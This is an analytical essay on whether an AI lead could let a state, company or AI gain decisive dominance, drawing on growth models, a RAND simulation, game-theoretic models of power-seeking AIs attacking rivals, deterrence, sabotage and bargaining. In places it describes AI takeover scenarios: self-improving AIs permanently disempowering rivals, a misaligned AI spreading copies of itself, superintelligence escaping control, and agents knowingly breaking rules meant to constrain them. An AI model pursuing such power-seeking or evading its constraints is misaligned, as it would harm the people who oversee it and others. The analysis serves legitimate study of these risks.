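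A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson supposes that a company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in another nine months of monopoly, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later revised the essay to say that faster doubling is more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software, but still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the rest of the world.

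### A dangerous precedent

If a bloc outgrows the rest of the world, some of its members may later be outgrown by a smaller bloc within it. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who see this coming might prefer a world in which no one outgrows anyone else.

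Foresight would not protect everyone, though. Suppose that nobody joins a bloc that would later shrink and leave them out. A group of two is stable because neither member has a majority. A group of three is not, because two of them can exclude the third. A group of four is stable because it takes three to exclude one, and those three would then shrink to two, so one of them would refuse to join. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 hold together. So 64 of the 100 could outgrow the other 36 without fearing that some of them would be excluded next.

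Davidson offers four replies to the precedent objection. People might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. AI might let a bloc's members credibly commit to staying together. A shared ideology such as democracy might unite the bloc against outsiders, and no smaller group inside it would have a similar cause. Finally, if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

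Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The ideology reply seems weaker, since allies often discover new differences after defeating a common enemy. A government can hold a country together only while it controls whoever owns the AI, and in Davidson's coup scenario the government has already lost that control.

### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology could collect the rest, and raw materials did not run out, output could grow about a billionfold. A country that took nearly all of this energy would dominate economically whatever its share of output on Earth.

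Davidson leaves open whether a country could take so much more than its share. If the United States had 60% of world output, it might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries realised that letting it take everything would leave them powerless. It could claim more if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if it convinced other countries that it would respect their sovereignty.

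A temporary lead could become permanent even if each economy claims resources in space only in proportion to its output. Technology probably has limits, and a leader that reaches them first will slow down while others catch up. If the leader has 90% of world output at that point and uses it to claim 90% of the solar system, the others may eventually match its technology but will still have only a tenth of the energy. This effect seems more certain than a winner-takes-all race into space, but it requires the leader to have already outgrown the others.

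### Sytsma's model of a widening gap

Davidson's argument depends on growth accelerating. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, asks more generally when a lead in AI widens and when it fades. Sytsma says a country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore balance. A country with such an advantage may not want to dominate anyone, and its wealth may not translate into military power.

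Technological leads usually fade. Britain lost its near-monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, as Sytsma recalls in a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading US models at a fraction of the cost. But a country that can build an equally good model may still lack the data centres to run it widely, or companies that know how to use it.

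The model therefore follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap T measures how good their AI is, the deployment gap D how widely their economies use it, and the hardware gap H how much computing infrastructure they have. All are logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. In plain notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

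- Change in T = a·T + p·D
- Change in D = q·T + b·D, minus a penalty if D is greater than H
- Change in H = m·Y + c·H

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. If a is negative, the technology gap fades as the follower catches up. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap widens on its own, as in an intelligence explosion. The other numbers link the gaps: p is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, q is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and m is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware. Y, the gap in income per person, equals T + D if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful. The leader's initial head start also adds a fixed amount to each gap while it lasts.

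A lead can widen even if a, b and c are all negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

p·q > a·b.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Wider use improves the technology, which leads to even wider use, and together these effects act faster than the two gaps fade.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it has computers to run, so H takes the place of D in the technology equation. The lead then widens if

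p·m > a·(c + m).

In this second loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI as a result, and learns from that use. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader, because the follower is too poor to build as much.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, whether the lead widens or closes depends on how much hardware is available. All three gaps fade at 15% a year (a = b = c = −0.15), with p = 0.2, q = 0.4 and m = 0.05. If hardware is plentiful, p·q (0.08) exceeds a·b (about 0.02), so the lead widens. If hardware is scarce, p·m (0.01) is less than a·(c + m) (0.015), so the lead slowly closes. But if m were 0.1, p·m would be 0.02 and a·(c + m) would be 0.0075, so the lead would widen even with scarce hardware. Slow investment would delay the widening of the income gap, but could not reverse it when hardware is plentiful.

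### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's.

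| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

To become a hundred times richer than an initially equal follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If their populations were equal, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would then be spending ten times the follower's entire income. In the remaining runs, the lead widened so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

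In the model, a six-month head start is a period during which outside advantages add to the leader's gaps, and the size of those gaps when it ends varies greatly from run to run. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan estimated in October that the United States was about six months ahead of China. He was estimating how far China trails, so the six-month row does not apply to the present.

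Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove two. The flywheel usually ran short of hardware before the gap became that large. According to the summary, runs with an intelligence explosion took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 14.5 years for the other runs. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

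Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. One set of policies, called full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. In the other 88%, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Policies that limited the spread of the leader's AI to other countries did much worse, and acting earlier generally worked better.

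The 12% figure depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Even the strongest version lowers a by only 0.06. If a starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the leader's technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that halted AI research altogether might do better, but the model does not include one.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The simulations show how often the lead widened among the combinations Sytsma chose to test. Sytsma drew the technology feedback, a, uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. In this model, the lead is guaranteed to widen whenever a is positive, so the chosen range ensured that result in about 62.5% of runs, whatever the other values were.

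About 2,500 runs had a positive a, meaning that a lead in technology reinforced itself, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. About 5% of the roughly 1,500 other runs did. The overall chance of a hundredfold gap therefore depends mostly on how likely the reader thinks a self-reinforcing lead is. Someone who accepted everything else in the model would get a 13% chance if they put that likelihood at 10%, and a 42% chance if they put it at 50%.

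The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma started with Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast. Sytsma also assumed that half of the extra progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that half would remain as a lead after rivals copied the rest. This gives about 0.53 a year. That figure is a fixed amount added to the technology gap each year, but the model uses it as a compound growth rate, so the gap grows by a larger amount each year.

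Because the gap is measured as a logarithm, compounding it makes the ratio between the two technologies grow very quickly. Suppose the leader's technology is 1.65 times as good as the follower's, a gap of 0.5, and only a affects the gap. With a = 0.1, the leader's technology is 40 times as good after 20 years. With a = 0.3, it is more than 20,000 times as good after only ten. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size.

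Sytsma acknowledges that there is no experience from which to estimate p and q, and so varies them from 0 to 1. The model also leaves out alliances, third countries, and trade in goods and services, and assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. Sytsma measures income per person, so a hundredfold gap would mean only a 25-fold gap in total output if the follower had four times the leader's population.

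The two inequalities are more reliable than the percentages. They show that a leader can pull further ahead while rivals copy the technology, if the leader learns enough from using AI and reinvests enough of its earnings. The simulations suggest that this would rarely produce extreme dominance within 20 years unless AI also sped up its own development.

### A race with no finish line

The Harvard economist Jason Furman expects the best AI to matter less and less to most of the economy. He said in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (September 2026) that the race has no finish line, so nobody can win it. He compared AI developers to makers of ever faster cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but 100 is plenty for nearly everyone else. If he is right, a country's economy would depend much more on how well people use AI in their jobs than on whether the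 country had the best model.

Furman also doubts that AI companies will dominate their markets as Google and Meta did. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a Claude user loses nothing if a friend uses ChatGPT, and can switch fairly easily. He thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge from spreading between the United States and China, although a country might protect "a small edge".

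So far the economic evidence fits a race without a finish line better than a runaway leader. Furman sees large effects from building data centres but no very large gains in productivity, so the loop in which output is reinvested in AI labour, which then produces more output, has barely begun. Yet the leader in such a race can still keep pulling further ahead. Furman's emphasis on how people use AI is also compatible with Sytsma's model, in which wide use and reinvestment can widen a lead even as the technology spreads.

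The car comparison works if extra capability has little effect on the rest of the economy. Furman makes exceptions for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research, where only the best may be good enough. Research is the exception that matters for growth, because if the best AI makes discoveries that speed up everything else, its owner gains much more than the car comparison suggests. Furman agrees that success in cybersecurity and military matters depends on how a country's AI compares with its rival's, so even a small edge could be important there.

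## When a leader could disable its rivals

Even a small advantage could be decisive if it lets the leader strike before its rivals are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. Their model leaves out a lot, but it shows which quantities matter.

### Lag, attack and defence

They imagine two AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed a defence, and fails against a rival that has. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

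- Takeoff time is how long a new AI needs before it is acting on its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag is how long after the leader the follower starts its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs to plan and complete a defence.

The leader's attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower's defence is ready after the lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out, and the leader prevails if

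attack time < lag + defence time.

A ten-year takeoff is therefore no safer for the follower than a ten-day one if the other three times stay the same.

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader strikes 100 days after its own takeoff ends. The follower would have been ready on day 101 (51 + 50), so only one AI is left. Now suppose both AIs have fewer resources, and attack and defence each take 50% longer. The leader strikes on day 150, but the follower has been ready since day 126 (51 + 75), so both survive.

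Scarcity helps the follower in this example because it adds 50 days to the attack and only 25 to the defence. If better AI instead halved both times, the leader would strike on day 50, and the follower would not be ready until day 76. A fixed lag therefore becomes more dangerous as attack and defence get faster. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however fast both are.

The leader also wins whenever the lag is longer than the attack time, however quickly the follower can defend itself. With a three-month lead, any attack that takes less than three months will succeed. The leader is certain to win in four of the six possible rankings of the three times by length. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take only days. If this person assigns those four rankings a combined probability of 92%, the chance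 of a single winner is at least 92%. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, each slightly uncertain, the chance is about 0.3%. The model can therefore produce almost any forecast, depending on the inputs.

### When an attack is worth the risk

In the simple model the leader attacks automatically. A second version lets it weigh the risk. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, the leader attacks when

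p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and not attacking is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, because little happens to an attacker that fails, the leader will attack when its chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack is worth −100, the chance has to be above 80%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leader to value victory far more than peace, since a rival left alone may get in its way or overtake it. They expect the follower to defend itself even if the defence will probably come too late, because being attacked while undefended is about the worst outcome it could face. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless a failed attack would do them great harm. A failed attacker might lose trade with its rival, face sanctions from other AIs or suffer retaliation. Nuclear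 retaliation would do by far the most harm, so a leader's decision to attack depends largely on whether it could prevent such retaliation.

### A follower that strikes first, and more than two rivals

The follower could attack too, but its attack comes later by the length of the lag. It succeeds only if

lag + attack time < the leader's defence time.

In the example, the follower could not strike until day 151. A leader that chose to defend itself would have its defenses ready on day 50, and a leader that chose to attack would strike on day 100, while the follower was undefended. A follower that knows it is behind therefore has little reason to attack. But an AI may not know whether it is six months ahead or six months behind. This uncertainty makes both AIs more cautious, because each might be about to attack a rival that can strike sooner.

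With several rivals, the leader has to win each of these races. Suppose that three rivals trail by 80, 60 and 20 days, and that an attack again takes 100 days and a defence 50. The leader's attacks would be ready on day 100. The first two rivals would not have their defences ready until days 130 and 110, but the third would be ready on day 70 and would survive. The leader may also have to divide its resources between its attacks, which would slow each one.

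A leader's chance of defeating all its rivals can be much lower than its chance of defeating any one of them. With a 90% chance against each of five rivals, it has only a 59% chance of beating them all if the outcomes are independent. The outcomes might not be independent, since rivals that run similar software could share a weakness. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more varied population of AIs would be harder to defeat, but acknowledge that it might also be harder to align.

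### The assumptions that matter most

The simple model makes eight assumptions. The versions above relax four of them: that the leader attacks and the follower defends, that both do so automatically, that each knows its position, and that there are only two AIs. The other four remain:

- An attack is certain to succeed against an incomplete defence and certain to fail against a complete one.
- There is only one round.
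- Neither AI knows what the other has chosen when it makes its own choice.
- The AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

The first of these is why takeoff doesn't appear in the formula. In the model, a vastly superior attacker has no better chance than a slightly superior one, so it makes no difference how far ahead a takeoff puts the leader. Bostrom thought that the shape of a takeoff did matter. In his example, AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and another three to become strongly superintelligent. A project six months ahead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival got to the nine-month point.

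Economists who study conflict usually assume that the chance of victory rises with resources. In one common formula, a leader with R times its rival's resources wins with probability R^m / (R^m + 1), where m measures how strongly resources decide the outcome. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability counts as a resource and m is 1, the leader's chance of winning is 55% in the first case and 89% in the second. If m is 3, the chances are 63% and 99.8%. Nobody knows what m would be for a conflict between superintelligences.

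Allowing more rounds could help either side. A leader that loses little by failing can try again, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. But a follower that survives the first attempt has been warned and gets more time to build a defence.

The assumption that bargaining is impossible may matter most. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a leader could take the follower's concessions and then attack anyway. If the two could make a deal that both would keep, the leader could win the race without destroying the follower.

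### Whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity to estimate attack and defence times. Most of the work they cite finds that attackers have the advantage, but the balance may depend on how much each side invests. If a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find the same number at random, the defence holds only if the defender has found and fixed every flaw that the attacker found. The chance of this is 10% if each finds one flaw, 0.4% if each finds five, 10% again if each finds nine, and 100% if each finds all ten. More investment by both sides can therefore help the attacker for a long time and then suddenly help the defender.

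AI could make it easy to find nearly all software flaws, but somebody still has to fix them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades. Some systems cannot stop running for long enough to install an update, and some depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. A web browser such as Chrome is more resilient because its developer updates it often. An advanced AI might update its own software just as often, but it would still need electricity from an unpatched grid.

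Rendall and colleagues cite reports that METR and OpenAI published in August 2026 on a hacking incident involving AI agents and the company Hugging Face. They use the incident as evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. It also shows that AI can be a real threat to computer systems, but it cannot settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because a successful attack does not reveal how many others the defenders stopped.

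In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that there is a general answer. He writes that AI good enough to transform cyberattack would presumably also be good at finding and removing intruders, so the net effect would be unclear if both sides had it. It might even make war slightly less likely, because commanders who suspected that an enemy was inside their systems would hesitate to start a complicated operation. But if only the leader had such AI, it could gain a large military advantage, at least for a while.

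A successful cyberattack may not be an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, because the victim can repair its systems. Fearon argues that to disempower a state permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with physical force or overthrow the government. If the state has nuclear weapons, the attacker has to be confident that none of them will reach it.

### Whether nuclear weapons would protect a rival

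Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could otherwise subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it would no longer have to. An AI that could track every submarine and mobile launcher might provide such a monopoly.

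Fearon thinks that a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. A leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. For the first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same time. If a rival has 200 launchers and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of retaliation. The leader also couldn't test the whole plan in advance, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds.

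The rival can make the problem harder by adding decoys or moving its launchers at random. If a general chooses by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. States can also get around a missile defence. Concern about American defences appears to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

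If Fearon is right, even a country that outgrew the rest of the world could not simply conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win the auction even if it is weaker.

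He also expects a long delay between an idea for a weapon and its use, because somebody has to build the factories and the armed forces have to learn to use what the factories produce. The attack time is therefore long compared with a lead of a few months. But a rival that needs new submarines to protect its deterrent faces similar delays, and Fearon acknowledges that it would help if the defender had time to adjust.

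Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rely on this. Fearon questions how useful it is to discuss superintelligence when we cannot yet conceive of it. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as with viruses before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

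Fearon's case is persuasive when the leader is a few months ahead and has to work with today's factories and armies. It gets weaker as the lead grows, because most of his examples are countermeasures people can already imagine. He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he does not expect such an AI.

Nuclear weapons would also protect only some rivals, because most states and all AI companies lack them. A nuclear power might deter an invasion but not the sabotage of its AI programme, since a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre is hard to believe. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, whereas a misaligned AI might care only about its computers and power supply. It could also become harder to deter as it spread copies of itself around the world.

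Mistaken beliefs about deterrence could be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that fears a first strike may be quick to launch its own weapons in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. AI makes such mistakes more likely because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, and two states might go to war, each believing it would probably win. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that everyone is in serious danger, whoever wins, if AI undermines it.

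### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants to race for a decisive military advantage has to assume that superintelligence would provide one and that governments know this. If so, rival governments should regard the project as a threat to their survival. The leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, thought they could still win, or did not know about the project, which would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

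Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model does not cover this kind of attack, because its AIs can act only after their takeoff. States can act earlier, and a short delay may be enough. In the 100-day example, sabotage that sets the leader back by two days reduces the lag from 51 days to 49. The follower is then ready on day 99, one day before the attack. A delay of more than 51 days would put the saboteur ahead, and the original leader would have to worry about being attacked. If defence takes longer than attack, delays only change who is ahead and cannot produce a balance.

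Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to disable its AI project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and as a last resort by striking its data centres. Its rivals would act because the project might give that state control over everyone or might escape its control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

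Critics doubt that states would have the means, the knowledge or the will:

- **Means.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Only the threat of missile strikes would then be left, which they consider dangerously unstable.
- **Knowledge.** According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a system like this is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks that countries can estimate how much computing power their rivals have. But they cannot easily tell what a rival uses it for, or see the research ideas that make it more productive.
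- **Will.** Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think that either might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The objection about will is probably the most serious, because the evidence that would persuade a government to act might come too late. History gives some support to this worry. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built their arsenals. Governments can be slow even when they have good information. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post,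 notes that two years passed between a defector revealing the Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. A leader that offered small concessions might need to stall its rivals for only a few months.

MAIM also conflicts with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposal to give each AI less information about its rivals, so that no leader can be confident that an attack will succeed. Under MAIM, states need more information about their rivals to know when to carry out their threats. Both proposals could be right, since one is about a leader deciding whether to attack and the other is about followers deciding whether to stop the leader, but it would be difficult to keep a rival's progress visible while hiding its weaknesses.

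### When self-interest favours a pause

Two states that fear each other's projects might both do better by holding back. The usual objection is that each would still gain by continuing if the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game between two states to work out when that objection holds, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Each state either races or pauses. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, in which case each state loses C. There is no such risk if the winner paused. A state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a quantity σ. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.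 In the equations, a larger σ means that speed and capability have less influence on who wins.

Suppose that the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But if the rival is already racing, pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

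| Winner's advantage (W) | σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion through a different argument, and call the situation a trust dilemma.

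A large gap between the states can also make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway and would rather not risk a catastrophe. But the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

These thresholds depend on the assumed 15% risk. At 5%, with the first row's other values, a mutual pause is stable only if C is above about 2.9. The model's definition of a pause is also generous, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The states are in effect choosing between careful and careless development, so the results apply less well to an indefinite ban, under which nobody would win. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including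 that there are only two states, that they choose once and that the race ends when one succeeds. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters by researchers, the creation of national AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Most of this evidence concerns scientists and the public. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

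If governments do put C in the middle range, a pause depends on whether each can check that the other is keeping to it. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Brundage thinks that outward signs alone probably won't reveal what a data centre is doing, but that special hardware and a full accounting of each country's computing power might. He also notes that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, which is a long time compared with a lead of a few months.

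## Why rivals might bargain or merge instead of fighting

A deal can leave both a leader and its rival better off than a war would, even if everyone knows the leader would win, because fighting uses up resources the two could have divided. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model rules out such deals by assumption. Whether superintelligences could make them depends largely on whether each could trust the other to keep its word after circumstances changed. They may have ways of earning trust that states and companies lack. They might even agree to merge into one agent, which would produce a singleton without a conquest.

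### What both sides lose by fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever go to war. Both sides know in advance that war causes losses, so they should prefer to agree on some division of whatever is at stake and avoid those losses.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses resources worth 10, whoever wins. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and B expects 30 − 10 = 20. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 leaves B between 20 and 40, so both prefer it to a war. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the resources each side would lose by fighting, as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total loss from the war.

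A deal may still be bad for the weaker side. If A had a 99% chance of winning, A would expect 89 from fighting, so B could hope for at most 11 from a deal and might have to settle for nothing.

Fearon points out that this model measures the losses from war relative to the value of winning. For superintelligences, the prize could include most of the sun's energy, and an AI that cares about resources on that scale may regard the losses from a war on Earth as small. If each side would lose 1 instead of 10 by fighting, the range shrinks from 60–80 to 69–71, and a small disagreement or a small change in the odds is enough to close it.

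### Why rational rivals might fight anyway

Rivals may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 70%, while B has a secret weapon and puts B's chance at 60%. A wants at least 60 and B wants at least 50, which together is more than there is to divide. B could tell A about the weapon, but then A could prepare for it. B would also have a reason to claim such a weapon if it had none, so A has little reason to believe B. Fearon considers private information combined with reasons to lie one of the two persuasive explanations of war between rational states. This explanation probably applies strongly to AI, because rivals have such difficulty measuring each other's strength.

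Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 70% now and will be 95% next year. Next year A will expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting and accept no less, so B can expect at most 15, which is less than the 20 it expects from fighting now. A would be willing to promise B 25 next year, but B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise when the time came.

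The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let A's chance be p₁ now and p₂ next year. B expects 1 − p₁ − c_B from fighting now, and the most that A can credibly leave B next year is 1 − (p₂ − c_A). Fighting now is better for B if

p₂ − p₁ > c_A + c_B.

B fights if the shift in power exceeds the total cost of war. Here the shift is 25 and the cost is 20. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a more general version of this condition for rivals who divide a stream of income year after year. The rising side can offer its rival at most the whole of this year's income, which is little to a rival that cares about all the years to come. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of all future income, and a rise from 70% to 95% makes very patient rivals fight if that fraction is less than a fifth. Under Fearon's own condition, a smaller shift is enough to cause a war, because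 he lets the rising side make all the demands and so keep everything that peace saves.

An intelligence explosion could shift power quickly. If capability began doubling every month instead of every year, a leader three months ahead might see its chance of winning a war rise from 55% to 89%. If that shift were about to happen, its rival would do better to fight at once unless the two sides' combined losses from war were at least 34% of the value of the prize. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war.

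B could have reason to fight even if it expects no attack because, as Fearon stresses, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A leader that sincerely intends never to attack could therefore still provoke a war. It might prevent one by giving up part of its new strength, for instance by handing over chips or slowing its research. In the example, B has no reason to fight if A's chance of winning rises no higher than 90%.

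A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem, even if neither side is growing. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If A wins 85% of the time when it strikes first and 55% of the time when B does, A needs at least 75 to be sure it won't attack and B needs at least 35, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubted that such advantages often rule out peace completely, because European leaders did not think in those terms even in July 1914. But those leaders commanded armies that needed weeks to move. Superintelligences may be much closer to the gunslingers if attacks take less time than defences. Repeated dealings would not help, because a permanently disabled victim cannot punish the attacker next time.

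Powell adds that peace can leave both sides worse off than war if each has to keep guarding against the other. If A and B each had to spend 12 on defences to maintain a 70–30 division, A would end up with 58 and B with 18, and both would do better by fighting. They would do better still if they could trust each other enough to disarm.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Superintelligences might be able to solve commitment problems that people cannot. If Anyone Builds It suggests that they could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Rendall and colleagues say advanced AI might also let countries make binding commitments, though countries could use this ability for threats as well as promises. In the example, A could show B code that ensures A will still leave B 25 next year. B would then get 25 instead of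 20, and A would get 75 instead of the 60 it expects from a war now.

But inspection does not always favour peace. Powell notes that in the late 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions. It went to war after becoming more confident about his aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them. An AI that reads its rival's goals could likewise find that it is unwilling to satisfy them.

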